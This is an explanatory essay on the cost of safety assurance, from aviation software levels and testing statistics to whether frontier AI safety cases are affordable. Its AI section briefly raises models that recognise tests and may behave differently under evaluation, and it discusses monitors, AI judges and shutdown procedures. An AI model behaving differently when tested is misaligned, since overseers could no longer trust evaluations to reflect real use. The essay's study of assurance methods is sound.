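# The Cost of Safety Assurance as Stakes Rise, and Whether Frontier AI Safety Cases Are Affordable

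## Assurance levels, safety cases and what counts as their cost

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough, which is separate from the work of making it safe. Inspecting a sound bridge does not strengthen it, but without an inspection nobody has good grounds for driving across. Criticality is the severity of the harm that would follow if a system or component failed. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power demand more assurance as criticality rises, and the additional assurance costs more money.

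Software on an airliner ranges from flight control, where a fault can bring the aircraft down, to seat-back entertainment, where a fault can interrupt a film. If flight-control software costs several times as much per line because it needs much more rigorous checking, what would equal rigour cost for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems? And could frontier developers, the companies that train such models, afford it? Aviation engineers agree fairly precisely on what rigour means for flight-control code, but there is no such agreement for frontier models, and "cost" can refer to several different expenses.

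### How a hazard becomes a level

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) breaks traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system is to do in it, and look for circumstances in which the two together could lead to harm (the hazard analysis). They then write safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. Next they specify how the system will work, build it and verify it, and finally they argue that all of this is enough. Verification means checking by review, testing, analysis or proof that a system meets its specification, so it cannot catch a hazard that the specification left out. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure of verification. They trace the failures that have occurred to faulty requirements, as in the 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had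 not dealt with a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor.

Stopping on the runway illustrates how the analysis works. SAE's *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example*, a guide from the engineering society behind aviation's process standards, follows this function through the braking system of a hypothetical aircraft. An analyst first asks how the function can fail and what would happen next. Each answer is a failure condition, which the analyst sorts into one of five severity classes defined by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

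If an aircraft's brakes fail completely at touchdown and the crew had no warning, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway at speed. A failure condition that would kill two or more people is normally classed as catastrophic. If a warning comes on an hour before landing, the crew can divert to a longer runway and have fire engines waiting, so the analyst might argue for a lower class, perhaps hazardous. The braking function takes its assurance level from its worst failure condition, which here is the catastrophic one.

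The class then determines how rare the failure must be. A catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives one explanation of the figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, and none of these 100 conditions is to occur in the fleet's lifetime, the probability of each must be about 10⁻⁹ per hour or less. The figure has stayed the same even though fleets have since grown much larger.

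The class also determines an assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the function. In civil aviation this is the development assurance level, or DAL, and it runs from A for catastrophic failure conditions to E for those with no safety effect. Our braking function and its software both start at DAL A. If an independent backup could stop the aircraft by itself, the engineers could argue that the software needs a lower level. Passenger entertainment is level E, so its makers need only show, for example, that it cannot start a fire or interfere with anything that matters.

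Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists the objectives for each level of DO-178C, the current guidance for airborne software. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Level A has only two more objectives than B, but people who did not write the software must check 33 of them, against 21 at B. At level C the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own, a criterion that engineers call MC/DC. Rushby points out that the targets are failure rates but the objectives all concern correctness, and that nobody wrote down why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer by the required factor.

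A level belongs to a function in a particular aircraft. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and never software by itself. A frontier developer is in the opposite position, since it sells one model for uses that it mostly cannot foresee. Until somebody states a use and the harm that could come of it, "equal rigour" does not pick out any level for the model at all. (A four-step scale of AI assurance levels, proposed in January 2026, grades audits of the companies.)

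### Four scales, roughly compared

Other industries have their own scales. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Car makers use ISO 26262, whose automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) rise from A to D, the opposite direction from aviation's letters. ISO 26262 also has a grade called QM for hazards that need only ordinary quality management. For computer security, the Common Criteria define evaluation assurance levels (EAL) from 1 to 7.

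| Severity class in aviation | Allowed probability per flight hour | DAL | SIL | ASIL | EAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 4 | none, or D | 5 |
| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 3 | D | 5 |
| Major | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 2 | B or C | 4 |
| Minor | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 1 | A | 2 or 3 |
| No safety effect | no requirement | E | none | QM | 1 |

These rows are only rough equivalents, because engineers derive the levels differently. Esper, Nelissen and colleagues (2015), in *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?*, explain that a SIL expresses how unlikely a safety function must be to fail, whereas a DAL follows from the severity of the failure. An ASIL depends on severity, how often drivers are in the dangerous situation, and how well they could control it. Good controllability alone can lower an ASIL by two levels.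 Some charts put ASIL D beside DAL B and others beside DAL A, although a failing car endangers far fewer people than a failing airliner. Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues (2012), in *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards*, compared six industries and proposed only "tentative" classes of equivalence. Quéré and Baufreton (2017), writing for a French industry working group in *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système*, still treated the equivalence of the top levels as an open question.

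The EAL column is the least reliable in the table. The Common Criteria contain no rule for choosing an EAL. Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues (2012), in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*, suggested pairing EALs with security levels that also run from A to E, leaving out EAL6 and EAL7 because evaluations that strict are rare. But a security level measures how far a protection lowers the likelihood of a successful attack. In their example, a protection that makes a catastrophic attack only one step less likely would be DAL A for safety but only level D for security. Matching the letters directly, as the table does, would be wrong for that component.

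### Following a standard and arguing a case

Under a standard, developers show that they have done what the standard lists. Some standards prescribe methods, while others, such as DO-178C and its predecessor DO-178B, set objectives and leave the methods to the developer. Either way, as Rushby observes, a committee worked out why the listed work should make a system safe, and usually nobody recorded the reasoning. Standards draw on a great deal of experience and set a reliable minimum. But for an unusual system, a standard may require needless work on one part and too little on another, and because the argument is implicit, the shortfall can go unnoticed.

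A safety case is an explicit, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four components and sketches them for an imaginary model. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 10⁻⁷. The argument is that the model is too weak to cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence is test results and reports from external red-teamers. The scope is release through an online interface, with a margin for later improvements to the model. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

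A safety case's top-level claim is the statement it is meant to establish. Any failure rate in that claim is separate from the confidence readers should have in the claim, though they often confuse the two. If the claim is "fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours", confidence is the probability, given the argument and the evidence, that the system's failure rate is in fact that low. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident in each of twenty such claims expects to be wrong about one of them, however low the failure rates are.

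Rushby thinks a safety case could give stronger assurance for less money than following a standard, because the developer can drop work that does nothing for the system in hand. That is plausible, but he offers no measurements. A whole industry shares the expense of settling the argument behind a standard, whereas the author of a safety case has to construct an argument and somebody else has to review it from scratch. The review can go badly wrong. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent inquiry found its safety case worthless. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

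### How safety cases reached frontier AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, energy, petrochemical and transport companies had mostly shown safety by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a company could follow every rule without ever examining its system as a whole. The safety case spread as the alternative, first through those industries and later to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars.

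Safety cases came to frontier AI in 2024, when Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. proposed them and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme. The institute went on to publish sketches and templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's policy for all its frontier models, and it typically sets out which precautions each dangerous capability would require. A safety case concerns one system. Showing that the company followed its framework is not enough, because the safety case must also include an argument that following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

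The EU and California have set looser requirements than a safety case. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report on their risk assessments. Neither law, as enacted, requires a safety case by name, though a developer could use one to show that it complies.

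Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI researchers and nuclear engineers mean the same thing by "safety case". In the older industries, the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases start when the model is finished and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. The cost of a case that begins after training is mainly the cost of testing, whereas a case that accompanies the model from the first design decision changes how the company does nearly everything. Comparing the cost of the first kind with the cost of assurance in aviation therefore makes frontier assurance look cheaper than it is.

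### Four kinds of cost

For the aircraft brakes, one cost is checking, which includes the reviewers, the testers and their tools. Another is the rigorous process around the checking, in which the team plans the work, controls every version, writes detailed requirements and traces each one down to the code and back. In practice the two costs overlap. As Rushby explains, developers must derive the MC/DC tests from the requirements but measure their coverage on the code. They can only succeed if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so what looks like a testing objective also adds a large cost for writing requirements.

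Added hardware and redundancy are a separate cost. The brakes may need a second channel, or a guard, which is a simpler and strongly assured component that checks or blocks the outputs of a less trusted one. This spending can reduce other costs, since a good backup may justify a lower assurance level for the main software. Guards also cost money to run. A monitor that checks every answer from a frontier model uses computing power for as long as the service is open.

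Delay is also a cost, though it seldom appears in a project's accounts. During the checking, the product earns nothing and its users go without it. Generations of airliner come ten or twenty years apart, so a manufacturer can tolerate a slow approval, but a frontier model may have only months before a rival overtakes it. A six-month delay could easily cost its developer more than the salaries of everyone doing the checking.

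A figure for how many times more the top level costs than the bottom one is therefore hard to use on its own. Quéré and Baufreton rank the effort for airborne software as about equal at levels A and B, far lower at C and far lower again at D. Their ranking covers only software work, so it leaves out the second brake channel and the lost months.

### Who pays, and what "affordable" means

The developer pays for most of this at first and recovers what it can from customers. Regulators also have to pay people to read the evidence. Rushby reported in 2011 that the European certification agencies charged applicants a fee, while the FAA charged none and relied heavily on delegation, in which a company's own staff carry out approval work on the regulator's behalf. Delegation moves the expense from the taxpayer to the manufacturer. It also means that the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking,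 though Rushby notes the counter-argument that they know the system better than any outsider could. The public pays through fares and taxes, and it bears any risk that the assurance missed.

"Affordable" can then mean that the developer is able to pay and stay in business, which depends on its revenue and on what competitors have to spend. It can also mean that the harm averted is worth the money, whoever provides it. In the simplest version of the second test, if assurance and the repairs it prompts lower the yearly probability of an accident from *p* to *q*, and the accident would cause harm valued at *H*, the work is worth up to (*p* − *q*) × *H* a year. The formula includes repairs because assurance averts harm only if it changes what somebody does.

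Suppose assurance work meets the threshold in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, cutting the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people from one in ten thousand to one in ten million. It would save about a tenth of a life a year in expectation, which justifies spending about $1 million a year at an assumed $10 million per life. If the event would kill a million people, the same arithmetic justifies about $1 billion a year. The justified spending depends almost entirely on the size of the worst case and on probabilities that, for frontier AI, are mostly guesswork.

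The two tests can easily give different answers. A rich developer may be able to pay for work that averts very little, while a small one may be unable to pay for work that would be well worth it to everyone else. An economist also cannot simply look up *H*. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the tolerability of risk as a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They cite a judgement that death by self-driving car is a hundred times less tolerable than death in an accident caused by a human driver.

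## How much evidence a stricter safety claim needs

The most direct evidence that a system rarely fails is a long test run without a failure. A short calculation gives the length of run a claim needs, so the cost is easy to work out in advance. A claim ten times stricter needs ten times as much testing.

### The 3/r rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, and its failures are independent. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). An assessor wants a test long enough that a system with a failure rate of *r* or higher would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing without a failure. Setting e^(−*rt*) equal to 0.05 gives *t* = ln(20)/*r* ≈ 2.996/*r*, so the system must run for about 3/*r* hours without failing.

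Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most *r*. It is not quite the same as confidence in a safety case's claim, but someone who starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely will be 95 per cent sure of the claim after the same 3/*r* hours.

Supporting a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major failure condition on an airliner, takes 300,000 hours without the failure, or about 34 years. A rate of 1 in a billion hours, the limit for a catastrophic one, takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running many copies at once does not shorten this enough. The fleet of 100 aircraft in Rushby's explanation of the 1-in-a-billion figure flies only about 10 million hours in its entire life. Supporting the claim for one failure condition would take 300 such fleets, all flying until retirement without the failure.

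Raising the confidence in a claim requires much less extra testing than claiming a lower failure rate. Going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence raises the requirement from 3/*r* to 4.6/*r*, and 99.9 per cent needs 6.9/*r*. In theory, a test with exactly one failure supports the same 95 per cent claim if it lasts 4.7/*r*. But engineers will normally fix the fault that caused the failure, which makes it a different system, and strictly speaking the test must then start again from zero.

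All of this holds only if the test resembles real use, the system stays the same throughout, and the testers notice every failure.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 describe how little anyone can do about these numbers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, considered a flight system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought developers could rarely afford to test more than ten.

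Reliability growth models, which extrapolate the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs, did not get around this problem when Butler and Finelli applied them to data from six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

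Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns of the same kind in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Frequent faults turn up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the system less. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

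Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour, a rate too low to establish by testing the whole system. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the true rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour.

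To find out whether two versions of a program fail independently, engineers would have to measure how often they fail together, which is too rare to test for. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably turn up no joint failures, even though they are a thousand times more common than independence would imply. Where failures are frequent enough to count, the evidence is against independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent versions would have produced. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail too.

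Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts with no view about a program, and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for another *t*. To do much better, the assessor must start with a strong belief in the program, based on evidence from outside the test. A development method's track record provides limited support for such a belief. If the method has succeeded in all of *n* past projects, the probability that it succeeds in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 92 per cent after ten successes, and this holds only if the new project resembles the old ones. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini expect combining all these sources to help, but by far less than the several orders of magnitude required.

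Systems that seldom have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the target in 1.3 years. They add that slow systems usually take longer over each input, and that somebody has to check the answers. Still, the number of decisions matters more than the number of hours. Draft guidance for Britain's nuclear industry, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/*r* rule, that claim needs 30,000 simulated demands, which is feasible. Plant designers then have to add separate protection to meet any stricter requirement.

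The 1985 edition of aviation's guidance on airborne software, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, set no numerical targets for software errors because no available method gave estimates that anyone could trust at the required level. From level C to level A, the failure-free test would grow ten-thousandfold, but DO-178C adds only nine objectives. The 1993 results limit what anyone can show before a system enters service. They do not imply that airliner software is unsafe, because a system may well be safer than its makers can prove.

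### The driving-miles calculation

Self-driving cars have a much looser safety target than airliners, but testing alone is still not a practical way to show that they meet it. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, a death rate no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

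That is the best case, because it assumes the cars kill nobody. If they cause deaths at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are actually 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a trial of 5 billion miles has only an even chance of demonstrating it. An 80 per cent chance takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Claims about common events need far fewer miles. For reported crashes of any severity, the requirement is 1.6 million miles without a crash, which the fleet can drive in a month.

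*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several such estimates, including RAND's 5 billion miles, for using a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula. It probably makes little difference to the 5 billion either, because a fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would cause about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to work reasonably well. A more serious problem is that developers keep updating the software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

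### From hours to answers

For a language model, it is more natural to count answers than hours. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most one answer in a million is seriously harmful, a developer needs about 3 million test queries without a seriously harmful answer. For one in a billion, it needs about 3 billion. The illustrative prices below are one cent per query when a computer can check the answer and ten dollars when an expert must judge it.

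| Claimed rate of harmful answers | Queries without a harmful answer | Cost at one cent each | Cost at ten dollars each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million | $30 billion |

Producing 3 billion answers is manageable. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people already send language models billions of queries a day. Most of the cost would come from judging the answers. If an expert needed five minutes for each one, 3 billion would keep about 125,000 experts busy for a year.

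A developer could save money by having an AI judge read every answer and send only the suspicious ones to the experts. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, the experts would have 3 million to read, at a cost of $30 million instead of $30 billion. If it missed a tenth of harmful answers at random, the developer could compensate with 11 per cent more queries. But more queries would not help if the judge always missed the same kind of harm, because it would pass every instance.

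The rule's other conditions are also harder to meet for a chatbot than for a brake. The test queries must resemble what users will ask, including users who are trying to cause harm. The model must also behave the same way in tests as it does in use, which is doubtful for models that recognise tests. Showing that a new model is 20 per cent safer than its predecessor takes roughly 20 to 40 times as many queries as showing that it meets a fixed limit, as in Kalra and Paddock's figures.

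At a billion queries a day, a rate of one in a billion allows a harmful answer every day. That may be tolerable for an offensive remark, but it is far too high for a catastrophe. The disaster in Buhl and colleagues' sketch has a yearly limit of 10⁻⁷. If one bad answer were enough to cause it, the permitted rate would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per answer. The failure-free run needed to demonstrate that rate would cost about $100 quadrillion at a cent a query, roughly a thousand times the world's annual output. Buhl and colleagues avoid this cost by arguing that the model is too weak to cause the disaster.

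### What could cut the bill

Evidence from before the test can replace some of the testing. But an assessor who uses Bayesian statistics has to state a complete prior distribution, giving a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anybody has grounds for so much detail. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) uses a conservative method that requires much less. The assessor states only a probability *θ* that the failure rate is already below some ambitious goal *ε*, and a floor below which no real system's failure rate could fall. The calculation then uses the prior distribution that gives the least favourable answer among those that fit these statements.

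If there are no failures, the number of miles needed to be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most *p* is ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*]/(*p* − *ε*), where *ε* is the goal rate and *θ* is the assessor's prior confidence that the cars meet it. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's case, with a goal 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million. One with only 10 per cent would need 476 million. By the same formula, the method requires fewer miles than RAND's figure once prior confidence reaches about 50 per cent.

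A very strong prior cuts the driving in this example by three-quarters. For a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, an equally strong prior would lower the requirement from 340,000 years to about 86,000. The result also depends on a constant failure rate, on miles that are independent, and on a goal well below the claimed rate. Above all, the 90 per cent has to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest the justification might come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, since nobody can yet prove a machine-learning system correct.

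Other researchers try to learn more from each test query. A model's answer varies from one attempt to the next, so each query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour. That probability is tiny for most queries but much larger for a few. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate these probabilities for a few hundred queries and take the ten highest. They rescale these so that the points lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, provided the extremes follow a pattern common in statistics. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

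Jones and colleagues used 900 test queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of set sizes and models, 72 per cent of their forecasts of the risk from the worst query were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. They tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, but not for the billions that a real service handles. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model.

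A forecast that is off by more than a factor of ten in a quarter of cases is a useful warning, but it cannot support a claim with 95 per cent confidence unless the developer adds a wide margin. Forecasting also reduces the amount of testing by less than it appears to. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of one particular harmful text directly, but when they counted any answer with useful instructions, they had to sample each query 100 to 500 times.

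Angell and colleagues found a way to do that last step with fewer samples. They build a deliberately unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, then sample answers from that version. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the unsafe version, so an answer the original would give a thousand times less often counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

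Their other results show why such estimates are needed. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. The AI judge has to be right about what is harmful, and the unsafe version has to misbehave in the same ways as the original, or the samples will miss some kinds of harm. Angell and colleagues tested small models on single questions from fixed lists. When they made harmless changes to the wording, the probability of a harmful answer often moved by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A precise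 estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the next, and the developer still needs a representative sample of what users will ask. If the same saving carried over to rates of one in a billion, which nobody has shown, it would cut the $30 billion bill to between $1.5 billion and $3 billion.

### How doubt adds up

Test results are only one part of a safety case, and a reader can doubt every other part too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works out how this affects a small piece of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The piece supports the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. That claim rests on three others: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within another five, and the company switches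 the model off within one more. Each of the three depends on its evidence and on a side-claim that the evidence is good enough. The argument also needs a side-claim that the three together are sufficient, so it depends on seven parts in total.

If the top claim needs all seven parts to hold, each part needs about 99.3 per cent confidence for the whole to reach 95 per cent. In the worst case, no two doubts overlap, so they add up. A total doubt of 5 per cent then leaves about 0.71 per cent for each part, which means 99.29 per cent confidence in each. If the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply, and each part needs the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for a larger argument and a stricter standard, again assuming equal confidence in every part.

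| Parts in the argument | Needed in each part for 95% overall | Needed in each part for 99.9% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 99.986% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 99.998% |

A 50-part argument is still small for a complete safety case. With 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, confidence in the whole argument would be only about 70 per cent, and with 95 per cent in each part it would be 8 per cent. In the strictest cell of the table, the chance that a given part is wrong can be no more than one in 50,000. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that the techniques used for everyday systems do not scale to that level of rigour.

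For a part that consists purely of test results, raising confidence from 95 to 99.998 per cent requires a failure-free run only 3.6 times as long. It is harder to be that confident that a company will switch off its most profitable model within a day, because the company could rehearse the procedure only some dozens of times and the rest is judgement about people. Running more test queries also doesn't make it any more certain that they resemble real ones. Barrett and colleagues think that even 99.3 per cent confidence would be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in their fragment.

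Every additional claim also lowers the total, so a careful argument that includes its assumptions scores worse than one that leaves them out. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which Barrett and colleagues follow, lets the assessor adjust the result by hand. Allowing this is sensible, but it makes the final figure more subjective. It is safer to use the calculation to find the weakest parts of a case than to quote the result as the probability that a system is safe.

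Independent supporting arguments, by contrast, raise confidence in a claim. Suppose two arguments each give 95 per cent confidence in the same claim, and either would be enough alone. The claim loses its support only if both are wrong. If they are fully independent, the probability of that is 0.25 per cent, so confidence rises to 99.75 per cent, which is more than each part of the seven-part fragment needs. A third such argument would raise it to 99.99 per cent, enough for each part of a 50-part case at 95 per cent overall. Building two or three moderately good arguments for a claim may well cost less than perfecting one.

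But arguments can share flaws, just as the three versions of the program could. Suppose that each argument still carries a 5 per cent doubt, and that 1 percentage point of it comes from a flaw common to both, such as a shared misunderstanding of how attackers work. Confidence in the claim then rises only to about 98.8 per cent, short of the 99.3 per cent required. Adding more arguments with the same flaw can never raise it above 99 per cent.

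## What avionics and automotive practitioners report each level costs

Developers of airliner software follow the process that DO-178C sets out for the software's level, rather than running the software for 340,000 years before it flies. Most of the cost is engineers' time, and few companies publish how much of it a certified program took. The public figures come mainly from people who estimate such projects, or who sell training, tools or parts to the companies that run them, and the figures differ widely. Level A software takes five to eight times as much work as level D software in one set of estimates, and about 1.6 times as much in another.

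### Lines of code per day

The higher estimates come from Rockwell Collins, an American avionics maker. In 2009 the company estimated for Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic management organisation, what it might cost to certify a future generation of aircraft radios. It put output at 3 to 12 lines of code per person per day at level A, 8 to 20 at B, 15 to 40 at C and 25 to 64 at D. These rates are too low to reflect coding alone, so they must spread all the work of a project, including requirements, reviews, tests and paperwork, over the lines in the finished software.

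At the level A pace, a program of 100,000 lines would take about 8,300 to 33,300 person-days, or 38 to 150 person-years at 220 working days a year. The same program at level D would take 1,600 to 4,000 person-days, or 7 to 18 person-years. The ranges for neighbouring levels overlap, so a fast team at level A would need fewer person-days than a slow team at level B. The program's complexity and the team's experience can affect the effort as much as a whole step in level.

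Eurocontrol's website no longer carries the report, and the numbers are hard to trace further back. According to *Functional Safety*, a cost guide from the Swiss engineering company Solcept, Rockwell Collins relied on "industry averages" and "industry established metrics" of unknown origin. Elsewhere in the report, Rockwell Collins gave different cost increases, with level C costing 54 per cent more than D, and B costing 43 per cent more than C. Together these make level B about 2.2 times as expensive as D, compared with slightly more than three times using the lines-per-day figures.

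### Hilderman's smaller steps

Vance Hilderman is a consultant whose firm, AFuzion, trains avionics engineers and helps companies through certification. His baseline in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* is ordinary software of decent quality, such as a good financial program. Its makers would score between 2 and 3 on CMMI, a five-step scale of how orderly an organisation's development process is. He estimates that level D software costs 15 per cent more than this baseline, and level C 35 per cent more than D. *UAV’s*, AFuzion's companion paper on drones, estimates that level B costs 10 per cent more than C, and level A 5 per cent more than B. Compounding these increases makes level A about 1.8 times as expensive as ordinary software.

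Converting Hilderman's percentages to person-days requires a starting point, so the table below assumes Rockwell Collins's estimate for level D and applies each percentage step from there.

| Level | Lines per day (Rockwell Collins) | Person-days for 100,000 lines (Rockwell Collins) | Person-days with Hilderman's steps above D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 25–64 | 1,600–4,000 | 1,600–4,000 |
| C | 15–40 | 2,500–6,700 | 2,100–5,400 |
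| B | 8–20 | 5,000–12,500 | 2,300–5,900 |
| A | 3–12 | 8,300–33,300 | 2,400–6,200 |

The two estimates are close at level C but no longer overlap at level A, where the Rockwell Collins figures are three to five times as high.

Hilderman explains each step in cost by the engineering work it requires. Level D consists almost entirely of normal good practice: planning, written requirements, tests of the high-level requirements, and version control. The big step comes at level C, where developers must also test the low-level requirements, run every statement of code during testing, check the design and code against written standards, and review everything more rigorously.

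Level B adds the rule that tests must take every branch in the code both ways. The low-level requirements already describe most of the program's decisions, so tests written for level C usually cover 80 to 90 per cent of the branches. Developers only have to pay for covering the rest and for more independent reviews.

The main extra expense at level A is MC/DC, the strictest test-coverage rule. AFuzion's *DO-178C Intro, Compliance* says level A costs only slightly more than level B if a project has good coverage tools, trained staff and thorough tests of the requirements. It calls the claim that level A costs at least 30 to 50 per cent more a myth.

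Hilderman's figures are not fully consistent with each other either. *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* also estimates that DO-178C raises initial software costs by 25 to 40 per cent overall, but its level-by-level steps compound to increases of 15 per cent at level D, 55 at C, 71 at B and 79 at A, all outside that range. In an older article that Solcept cites, Hilderman put level D at 40 per cent above uncertified safety software and B at 30 per cent above D, compared with 49 per cent above D under the newer steps.

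### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Solcept gives an overall factor of 7 for software at levels A and B, relative to a product that works under normal conditions and has little documentation beyond the code and manufacturing data. A company that already writes requirements, reviews its work and tests it has a factor of 3, so the same software costs it only 2.3 times as much as usual. Aviation Week's *While It Might Take Only One Man-Year* uses an even smaller baseline. It compares one person-year to write a piece of level A code with 6 to 10 person-years to complete its certification, depending on how well the engineers know the process.

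| Estimate | How much the top costs | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| Hilderman | 1.8 times | ordinary software from a fairly orderly company |
| Solcept | 2.3 times | structured development with requirements, reviews and tests |
| Rockwell Collins | 5 to 8 times | level D |
| Aviation Week | 6 to 10 times | writing the code and nothing else |
| Solcept | 7 times | a working product with little documentation |

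Different baselines don't fully explain the gap between estimates, because Rockwell Collins also compared certified software with that of companies at CMMI level 2 or 3. According to Solcept, Rockwell Collins knew of Hilderman's estimate of 25 to 40 per cent extra effort and put the figure 75 to 150 per cent higher. Solcept takes this to mean that even level D software costs 2 to 2.9 times as much as ordinary software, compared with Hilderman's 1.15 times. At least one of these sources is wrong about how much of the work required by DO-178C an ordinary company already does.

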